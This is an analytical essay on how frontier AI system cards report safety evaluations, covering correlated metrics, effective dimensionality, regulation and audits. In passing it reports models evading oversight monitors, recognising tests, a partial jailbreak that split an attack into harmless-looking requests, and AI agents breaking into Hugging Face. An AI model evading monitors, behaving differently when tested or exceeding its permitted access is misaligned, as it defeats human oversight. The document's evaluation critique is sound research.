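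Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a detailed contents list. The company followed with version 5.2 in November. The table counts the lowest-level headings that name an evaluation or a set of results, and leaves out introductions, methods, discussions and conclusions.

| Area | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and automated AI research | 9 | Expert red-teaming, RNA design |
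| Cyberattacks | 9 | Writing exploits, resisting jailbreaks |
| Harmful requests and bias | 9 | Child safety, self-harm, elections |
| Safety of agents | 7 | Malicious coding, hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 23 | Reward hacking, honesty, evading monitors |
| Model welfare | 9 | Interviews, task preferences |

That makes 66 headings, and the chapter on capabilities has another 35. The number of metrics differs from the number of headings. One biology heading covers two long virology tasks, a multiple-choice test and a test of DNA design. But eight of the 23 alignment headings belong to a single automated audit, so their results may share scenarios and a judge. Three of the seven headings on agents cover the same attack (hidden instructions) in coding tools, on a computer desktop and in a browser.

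The list is a useful guide to content coverage. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about autonomous AI development or evading human oversight in six public benchmarks, but Anthropic's card has sections on both. Its coverage of bias is thinner. Desai and colleagues observed that BBQ accuracy, which correlates more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests, is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Of the three headings under "bias and integrity" in Anthropic's card, only BBQ is about stereotypes of social groups. The other two cover political even-handedness and elections.

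New cards also add subjects. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the card for version 5.2 has headings for sandbox escapes, publishing harmful content to public software registries, and goal-guarding (whether a model tries to protect its goals from training). None of these had its own heading in September.

### Several versions under one name

A score matrix has one row per model, but the September card's results come from several versions of the same model. Biology experts mostly tested an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The automated tests for novel weapons used the final version. Cyberattack skill was tested on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, and cyber safeguards were tested on Fable 5.1 with them on.

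Anthropic states which version of the model it used for each test and usually why. A helpful-only version, for instance, is less likely to look incapable just because it refuses. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but a reader who compares the results is comparing the dangerous skills of one version with the refusals of another.

The results for harmful requests show how much the version matters. Anthropic tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the share of responses that did not help with the harm. It did this through its programming interface, with no system prompt, and again with the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai:

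| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

Fable 5.1 is clearly last in the first column and practically level with the leader in the second. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.4, which means very little with only four models. But Fable 5.1's shift between the columns is larger than the error margins, so the second column adds information that the first doesn't contain. A developer that published only the claude.ai results would have hidden a weakness that matters to anyone who builds on the model without the claude.ai instructions.

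The table gives only one overall rate for the 16 policy areas. Anthropic explains in the text that most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Its later card for Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Some of these differences may be noise, but they are a reason to publish the category scores even where they usually agree.

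The Opus 5.5 card also reports both sides of the refusal trade-off. Among the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. This pattern suggests that Opus 5.5 is less strict than the other models, rather than better or worse at telling legitimate requests from malicious ones.

### What four exploit tests add to one another

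Anthropic's September system card has four tests of how well Mythos 5.1 can write exploits, which are pieces of code or data that use a software flaw to give an attacker control.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fixed programs check whether the model has reached each of 16 stages, from running the faulty code to taking full control. Anthropic ran five attempts at each flaw in each of two modes, or 410 in all. It reports the average number of stages reached, the percentage of stages reached across three attempts, and the number of full exploits (222).

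These three numbers come from the same attempts, and a full exploit tends to raise all of them, so they provide much less evidence than three independent measurements would. Comparing the two modes adds more. In the second mode, a model that stops early gets a prompt to keep trying. This raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 stages to 12.61, so stopping early had lowered its average by less than one stage.

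In the second test, OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw as well as exploit it, starting from about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The third test, Firefox 147, goes back to known flaws. It uses 50 categories of crashes that an older Claude model discovered in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Both tests give partial credit:

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
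|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control (count) | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 98.0% or more | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

In both tests, Opus 5 gets through the early stages nearly as often as Mythos 5 but falls behind at the last stage. On Firefox, it reached partial control but no further in 35 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 2 per cent for Mythos 5. The partial scores therefore provide information that the headline scores do not, and the pattern is more believable because it recurs in a second test.

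The evidence that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 is uneven. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's 17 successes on OSS-Fuzz, against 13 for Mythos 5, as a step up. The most favourable case is that Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 of Mythos 5's targets and on four more. Even that would be weak evidence, because if the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still if Mythos 5 succeeded on any target where Mythos 5.1 failed. The gap between 17 and 4 successes is too large to blame on chance. Results for individual targets would let readers run the exact test, and Anthropic could publish them under code numbers without revealing the flaws.

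ExploitGym, the fourth test, is the largest, with 869 known flaws. But 181 of them are in V8, like those in ExploitBench, and some of the 502 flaws in ordinary applications come from the same Google project as the OSS-Fuzz targets. Only the 186 flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are in a kind of software the other three tests leave out. Anthropic reports how many exploits each model completed within two hours and within six, but doesn't give a separate count for the kernel, which would show what ExploitGym adds. Outsiders also can't tell whether any flaw appears in two of the tests.

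In ExploitGym, a model must capture a secret value, and an AI judge then decides whether it used the intended flaw. Anthropic discloses that the judge is always the model under test. Since the judge can only reject successes, a model's score cannot exceed the number of secrets it captured. Still, Mythos 5.1 could beat Mythos 5 partly by judging itself more leniently. The check's developers compared it with transcripts that experts had reviewed, which helps, but using the same judge for every model would be better, as would publishing the number of secrets each model captured before the judge rejected any. That number may even be more relevant to safety than the final score, because attackers can also get in through flaws other than the intended one.

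All four tests stop once the model has a working exploit. Anthropic's higher tier of cyber risk is broader and describes a model that runs whole operations by itself, develops new attack methods and adapts to keep its access. The card does include tasks that resemble later stages of an attack, such as ransomware, data theft and self-replication, but Anthropic uses them to check whether an automated attacker can get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. Giving the same tasks to Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off would probably add more breadth than a fifth exploit test.

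### Why readers cannot stack one card on another

Changes to the tests make it hard to build a score matrix from successive system cards, even though a new card appears every few weeks. Anthropic, for example, updated its multiple-choice virology test to work with the settings of newer models. On the new version, Mythos 5 scores 0.59 and Opus 5 scores 0.55. On the old version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably regards these differences as unimportant, but the update reversed the order of the two models. A reader who took one score from each card would be comparing versions of the test as much as models.

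The harmful-request results for older models also differ from those in earlier cards because of what Anthropic calls routine updates. CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose real faults from Anthropic's past engineering work, has a slightly larger problem set than in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic notes both changes and reruns older models on the new versions, so comparisons within a card remain fair. But each comparison covers only a few models, nearly all of them Claude.

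The September card comes closest to checking breadth in its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 scores 160.73 and Mythos 5 scores 159.46, both inside that interval. Anthropic calculated its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. The width of an interval therefore shows how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included.

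The intervals are probably too narrow, because the random sets have most of their benchmarks in common. For a simple average of n independent scores with variance σ², the variance across random subsets of size 0.8n is

(σ² / 0.8n) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 σ²/n

The usual variance of an average is σ²/n, so the subset averages have only half the standard deviation that averages from new sets of benchmarks would have. The index is not a simple average, but the same problem applies. If the benchmarks also overlap in what they measure, even the wider interval covers only the uncertainty from choosing more benchmarks of the same kind.

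Anthropic reports no correlations between metrics for the weapons, AI research and cyberattack results. It does give error margins for some of these results, and for the RNA task it plots each model's individual attempts, leaving out any that scored below the median human. A reader can use the margins and plotted attempts to roughly estimate reliability.

### Disclosed gaps, doubts and disagreements

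Anthropic is fairly open about tests that no longer work. It dropped CyberGym, an earlier cyberattack benchmark, because models had reached its ceiling. It did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. It also plans to retire the DNA design test, because the scoring might pass a design that doesn't work biologically or reject a valid one. Removing such tests shortens a card without making it much less informative.

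In another case, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to fall in the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. This candour is useful, but it leaves the card without a clear answer on that risk.

The card also reports differing results on two tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as an older model, Mythos Preview, on LinuxArena but no better on SHADE-Arena. Averaging the two results would have obscured a possible increase in the ability to evade oversight.

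Against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 escaped notice in 22 per cent of LinuxArena attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview escaped notice in 15 per cent of attempts in both settings, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concludes that the newer model is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than its predecessor was at release. That conclusion depends on the monitors as well as the models, and the current monitor is itself based on a Claude model.

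cheema argues that the wording of Anthropic's November card leaves it unclear how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test during the alignment audit. The published 43 per cent counts only transcripts that scored 6 or more out of 10. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weaker evidence of recognition, or recognition with no visible effect on the model's behaviour. Publishing the full distribution of scores would show how many transcripts fall just below the cutoff.

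Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not explain what biology result would have moved Mythos 5.2 into the higher risk category. The November card widened one exercise to two scenarios with 16 participants each, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. In September, seven of nine participants in a single scenario had said much the same. More scenarios improve coverage, but without a stated threshold, readers can't tell how a different result would have affected the decision.

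Some of the automated biology tests have thresholds. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. These thresholds relate to known weapons, and Anthropic had already placed its recent models in that category as a precaution, so the results supported existing safeguards but led to no new decisions.

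### How independent are the outside testers?

An outside test is valuable partly because it may disagree with the developer's own. For the September card, METR ran three tests of AI research skill over ten working days. Mythos 5.1 did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear numerical goal. It fell short of experts in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments, which both depend more on judgement. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for tasks like the first. A single combined score would have hidden this contrast, which was central to METR's view that the model probably could not automate long research projects.

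But much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. The same applies to version 5.2, which METR (2026) called a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mostly on the training-speed task and on a questionnaire and interview with Anthropic. METR was not paid, and it drafted the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft in between. If Anthropic misjudged its own model, part of that error could carry over into METR's conclusion, so Anthropic's and METR's assessments together provide more evidence than one alone but less than two independent assessments would.

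The outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have less in common with one another. Anthropic's September card describes three:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws.
- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on many methods, on tasks of its own design.

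None of them obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Their agreement is stronger evidence than three runs of one test would be, because the attackers and some of the tasks were different. Trajectory Labs also found a partial workaround by splitting an attack into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. In four sessions, this produced an exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided. The card gives no result for the weaker model alone on those tasks, which would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

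### Evidence spread over several documents

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to specify which evaluations it had built after training the model. This disclosure bears directly on breadth, since two tests may agree only because the developer trained the model on similar material. A test built after training can't have shaped it, but may still resemble the training material.

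In the same revision, OpenAI explained how one test that tempts the model to misbehave relates to the training and to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A test modelled on a known incident is a good check that the developer fixed that problem, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to weigh the results together with the remaining failures, the findings on whether the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

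In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Greater strictness alone can't explain both improvements. The harder requests came from real use and from human testers trying to provoke failures. Separate results for each source would show whether the improvement holds in both, and a second comparison model from another developer would help readers judge its size.

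Google DeepMind and Anthropic both divide their evidence between documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. For its most advanced models, Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its risk evaluations in separate safety reports and summarizes them in the model cards. Anthropic publishes a system card for each release and a periodic risk report that covers all its models. The public version of the August 2026 risk report omits some of the measures that inform Anthropic's judgement about automated AI research because Anthropic considers them sensitive.

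Counting metrics in system cards would therefore favour developers who put everything in one long document. An auditor comparing developers should first collect all the documents that support each release and remove duplicate results.

### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules shape what the largest developers report. They call for evidence about severe risks but don't require developers to say how many separate things that evidence measures.

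California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It places the most duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With each new frontier model, these developers must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore comply without publishing any score for bias or everyday refusals.

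The act sets no standard for the number, reliability or independence of the tests. Its closest provision is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate that ban by describing several overlapping tests as independent confirmations, but the act does not mention overlap.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers method in more detail than the Californian act. The chapter sets a minimum for content coverage by requiring signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also make their evaluations reproducible, and ensure that the results are sound within the test and informative about behaviour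 outside it. These requirements could lead a regulator to ask whether several results depend on the same judge, although the code does not require developers to report reliabilities or correlations between metrics.

The code uses "independent" to describe outside evaluators. Two such evaluators who use the same benchmark would still count as independent, even though their results would largely repeat each other.

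Signatories report their reasons for releasing a model to the EU's AI Office. For each relevant evaluation, they include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. The public may see only a summary, which signatories publish if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. An official can see from five samples what a test looks like, but would need scores from dozens of models to estimate how much two tests overlap.

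## Writing a statement of evaluation breadth

Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting evaluations in more detail than current law requires. A developer that followed all of them would publish a much better system card, but it still would not have to measure how much its results overlap.

### What reporting standards already ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A reviewer awards one point, half a point or nothing for each. For full marks, the developer must report the exact model version, the number of items and runs, a measure of uncertainty and the base model of any AI grader. It must also give the score ranges that would indicate a dangerous capability or rule it out, and state whether it chose them before running the test.

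Most of these criteria apply to one evaluation at a time, so two tests that shared nearly all their questions could both fully meet them. The last group concerns the report's overall conclusions, a natural place to discuss overlap, but none of its criteria mentions it. The standard grades only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on badly flawed tests can comply. The standard would still help an auditor find shared judges by checking which evaluations name the same grader.

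In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the people and conditions behind an evaluation, and want evaluators to disclose their expertise, access to the model, funding and any outside review. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. The last two kinds of information help a reader judge whether two outside assessments are independent of each other. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date.

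*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard description of a single benchmark, with a field for similar benchmarks. Its example for BBQ lists three other bias tests. But ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to that of reasoning tests, so a list based on subject matter can mislead readers. Measured correlations would make the field more useful.

*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) describes a system that writes such cards automatically and checks each statement against its sources. The check does not cover what the card leaves out, and the paper warns that accurate statements can mislead if they omit relevant information.

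The most ambitious of these projects combines descriptions of benchmarks with published results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, their tool shows whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it are comparable. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

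The scores in this collection often conflict, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to build a score matrix from them. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Two published scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro were 20.9 and 61.8 per cent, perhaps because Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes.

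Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could safetywash by presenting complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation. They try to discourage this by giving no grades or pass marks, but admit they can't fully prevent it. A developer could document twelve tests perfectly without revealing that six of them are near-duplicates.

### What the statement should contain

The following statement of breadth is a proposal drawn from the research on correlated metrics and is not part of any of these standards. It would take a page or two of a system card, with the larger tables in a data file.

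| Part | What the developer prints |
|---|---|
| Claims | Each safety claim, with the metrics that support it |
| Model panel | Names, versions and families of the models, and how the developer chose them |
| Correlations | The full matrix, with the number of models behind each entry |
| Effective dimensionality (ED) | The value, a 95 per cent interval and the chance baseline |
| Loadings | How strongly each metric depends on each component that exceeds chance |
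| Reliability | A figure for each metric in the same panel, and which steps the developer repeated |
| Shared methods | Metrics that have a judge, format, scenario generator or run in common |
| General capability | Each metric's correlation with a capability score that contains no safety metrics |
| Untested risks | Items on an outside list of risks that no metric addresses |

The claims come first so that readers know what the numbers are for. The appendix to Wang and colleagues' agent-safety audit is a small precedent. It lists each result with its score, models, uncertainty and the claim it supports. Such a list also shows which claims depend on a single metric.

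ED needs an interval because estimates of it can be quite imprecise. When Sha and Zhao resampled their data 1,000 times, the 95 per cent intervals were between 0.7 and 3.2 units wide. With an interval three units wide around an ED of 3, a suite could be narrow or fairly broad.

The developer should choose the panel before seeing the correlations and give the statement an expiry condition. For example, the developer might promise to recalculate whenever it changes a judge or adds a metric, and at least once a year as new models appear.

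### An invented card with twelve metrics

Suppose a developer reports 12 safety metrics and has scores on all of them for 40 models. The developer ran each test often enough for every reliability to be at least 0.95. All the figures are invented, and higher scores are safer:

| | Six refusal metrics | Four conduct metrics | Two other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Harmful requests, long conversations, jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm, weapons | Honesty, avoiding flattery, avoiding reward hacking, accepting correction | Resisting hidden instructions, protecting personal data |
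| Correlation within the group | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with other groups | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with capability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scoring | AI judge | Same AI judge, one scenario generator | Fixed programs |

To calculate ED, the developer first adds up the squared entries in the correlation matrix. The 12 entries on the diagonal are all 1. The refusal metrics contribute 30 entries of 0.8, because each of the 15 pairs appears twice. The conduct metrics contribute 12 entries of 0.6, and the remaining 90 entries are 0.3. The sum is

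12 + 30 × 0.64 + 12 × 0.36 + 90 × 0.09 = 43.62

so ED is 12²/43.62, or 3.3. Twelve unrelated metrics in a panel of 40 models would have an ED of about 9.2. Resampling the model families might give an interval of 2.4 to 4.1.

The loadings give a better idea of what lies behind the 3.3:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal metrics | 0.86 | −0.30 |
| Conduct metrics | 0.55 | 0.61 |
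| Other metrics | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The first component explains 51 per cent of the variance. All 12 metrics load positively on it, but refusal dominates. The second component explains 18 per cent and separates models that behave better than their refusal scores suggest from models that behave worse. Its eigenvalue is 2.13, only slightly above the limit of about 2.0 that shuffled scores would produce in a panel this size. The last two metrics have no component of their own, but their reliabilities are so high that each clearly measures something the others mostly don't measure.

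Capability explains little of the correlation among the refusal metrics, which would still be 0.76 among equally capable models. The correlation among the conduct metrics would fall from 0.6 to 0.47, and their shared judge and scenario generator could explain some of the rest.

Now suppose the developer had saved money by running far fewer items, and every reliability was 0.7. Noise would reduce the correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.56, 0.42 and 0.21. The squared entries would add up to 27.49 and ED would be 5.2, so the suite would look much broader although the developer had measured nothing more.

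The statement also shouldn't turn ED into a percentage of useful metrics. Sha and Zhao divide ED by the number of scores and conclude that only 28 per cent of the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores carry independent information. The same division gives 28 per cent for the invented card, but that doesn't mean the developer could discard the other 72 per cent. If the developer kept only three refusal metrics, the card would no longer cover conduct or the two remaining subjects.

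### Two ways to describe the same suite

After running the cheaper version of the tests, the developer might print this paragraph:

> Our model performed strongly on 12 safety evaluations, which cover subjects including child safety, weapons, honesty and personal data. An analysis across 40 models found an effective dimensionality of 5.2, which confirms that our suite measures five independent aspects of safety.

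The scores and the 5.2 could both be correct. But the paragraph omits the reliabilities, the chance baseline and the overlap among the refusal tests, and it treats ED as a count of separate traits. After running the more reliable version, the developer should print something like this:

> We report 12 safety metrics. Six of them test refusal and rank the 40 models in our panel similarly (correlation 0.8), so readers should treat them mainly as one line of evidence about how readily the model refuses. Four test conduct, including honesty. These are less correlated (0.6), but all four use the same scenario generator and AI judge, which may explain part of their agreement. Our claims about hidden instructions and personal data each rely on one test. The effective dimensionality of the suite is 3.3 (95% interval 2.4 to 4.1), compared with about 9.2 for 12 unrelated metrics. This figure describes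 how scores vary across our panel, not how many risks we covered or how safe the model is. We did not test self-replication or large-scale manipulation, and we tested refusals only in English.

The second paragraph is longer and less flattering, but it still credits the developer for what it did. The child-safety result stays in the card, but readers will not mistake it for a sixth independent confirmation that the model is safe.

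### When the panel is too small

A developer may have comparable scores for only a few of its own models. With ten models, 12 unrelated metrics would have an ED of about 5.5, so even a very broad suite would look narrow. With so few models, the developer should say that it can't estimate breadth, and report any correlations with their intervals. Wang and colleagues, who had 18 models and five variables, likewise made no claim about underlying traits because parallel analysis found no component that exceeded chance.

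A developer with only a small panel of models should still complete the rest of the statement. It can list its claims, shared methods and untested risks without any other models, and can publish error margins from repeated runs. To calculate the correlations, it can run its private tests on public models.

### Keeping tests and scores confidential

Developers have good reasons to keep some test items secret, especially those about weapons, but they can publish a correlation matrix without revealing any of them. A matrix of scores is more sensitive, because a developer may not want to publish how a competitor's model did on a private test. Replacing the models' names with codes only partly solves this, since anyone could identify a model from its scores on public benchmarks if the file included them.

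If even the correlations are sensitive, the developer can follow the procedure that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for hazardous details, which is to give the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about it in the system card. For the invented card, the institute could confirm that it had recalculated the ED of 3.3 from the full matrix. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many evaluation details with outside organisations.

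### What it would cost

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time from evaluators who are already short of it. Most parts of this statement would need only a few sentences or a standard calculation. Running private tests on other developers' models would take the most effort.

Desai and colleagues used 1,050 hours of computing for 53 models and 56 benchmarks, or about 21 minutes for each combination. At that rate, 12 tests on 40 models would take about 170 hours on the same kind of chip, or 510 hours for three runs of each. Long agent tasks would take much more computing time, and nobody is likely to pay experts to test 40 models by hand. The developer can leave such tests out of the matrix and say so. It can also reuse the panel, since a new release adds only one row until the developer changes a test or the panel becomes outdated.

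### Raising ED without measuring more

If readers treated a high ED as a mark of quality, developers could easily raise it in several ways. Adding a column of random numbers to the invented card would raise ED from 3.3 to about 3.8, and adding five would raise it to almost 6 in a large panel. But adding a genuine seventh refusal test, correlated at 0.8 with the other six, would lower ED to 3.2.

A reader can detect this trick from the reliabilities, because a random column has a reliability near zero. The reader can also use them to apply Spearman's correction for ordinary noise. In the noisier version of the invented card, the correction returns the observed correlation of 0.56 to 0.8 and ED to 3.3. The developer should print both the corrected and the uncorrected ED.

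A stable but irrelevant metric would be harder to catch. For instance, the average length of a model's refusals might be nearly the same in every run and only weakly correlated with the other metrics. It would then have high reliability and raise ED much as a random column does. Statistics alone can't show it is irrelevant, but the developer would have to name the safety claim it supports.

Developers could also choose items for their effect on ED. Sha and Zhao got their ED of 37.8 by choosing 50 BigCodeBench tasks this way. They report only 4.2 for 50 random tasks, which looks too low, because the benchmark's overall ED implies about 19. Even compared with 19, their selection would have roughly doubled ED. Reporting parts of a benchmark separately can also change ED. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, adding a subtask of the reasoning benchmark BBH raised ED by 24 per cent, while adding a MATH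 subtask lowered it by 28 per cent.

The choice of models also affects ED. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and calculated ED in groups of 500. It was 2.65 for the weakest models and 1.40 for the upper-middle group, then rose again among the strongest. A developer could therefore nearly double its ED by picking a favorable panel of models. Choosing the panel in advance and repeating the calculation on the strongest models would limit this.

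The simplest protection is not to reward a high ED. A regulator that set a minimum ED would encourage developers to add noise. ED is most useful for checking claims that the results are independent.

### What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor can check some of the statement without any special access:

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Published statement | Whether ED, loadings and chance baseline follow from the matrix, and whether any correlation is too high for the stated reliabilities |
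| Score matrix with model families | Correlations, intervals and the effect of leaving out one developer |
| Item scores, repeated runs and stored responses | Reliabilities, and whether another judge changes the correlations |
| The tests and the models | Whether new runs give similar scores |
| Internal evaluation records | Whether the developer left out unfavourable metrics, runs or models |

The first three checks require data but no access to any model other than the second judge, so a university group could do them. The last two resemble the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes, which have four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system through an API and rely heavily on the company's statements. At the next, they spend at least several months, interview staff, examine samples of testing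 logs and repeat some of the company's evaluations.

An auditor would need the second level to tell whether a developer had selected favourable results. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level. Checking a breadth statement would be a small part of either audit. Auditors at the second level still assume that the records they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The two higher levels are meant to detect deception, but the methods for this were not yet ready when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

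Brundage and colleagues suggest handling confidential data with methods from company mergers, where a separate team examines sensitive files in an isolated environment. The environment should also stop the developer from watching the auditor's tests, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluation software that protects both the developer's and the auditor's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in public use.

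If a developer still refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. An auditor of the invented card who could not see the score matrix might count the six refusal results as one piece of evidence until the developer showed that they were more.
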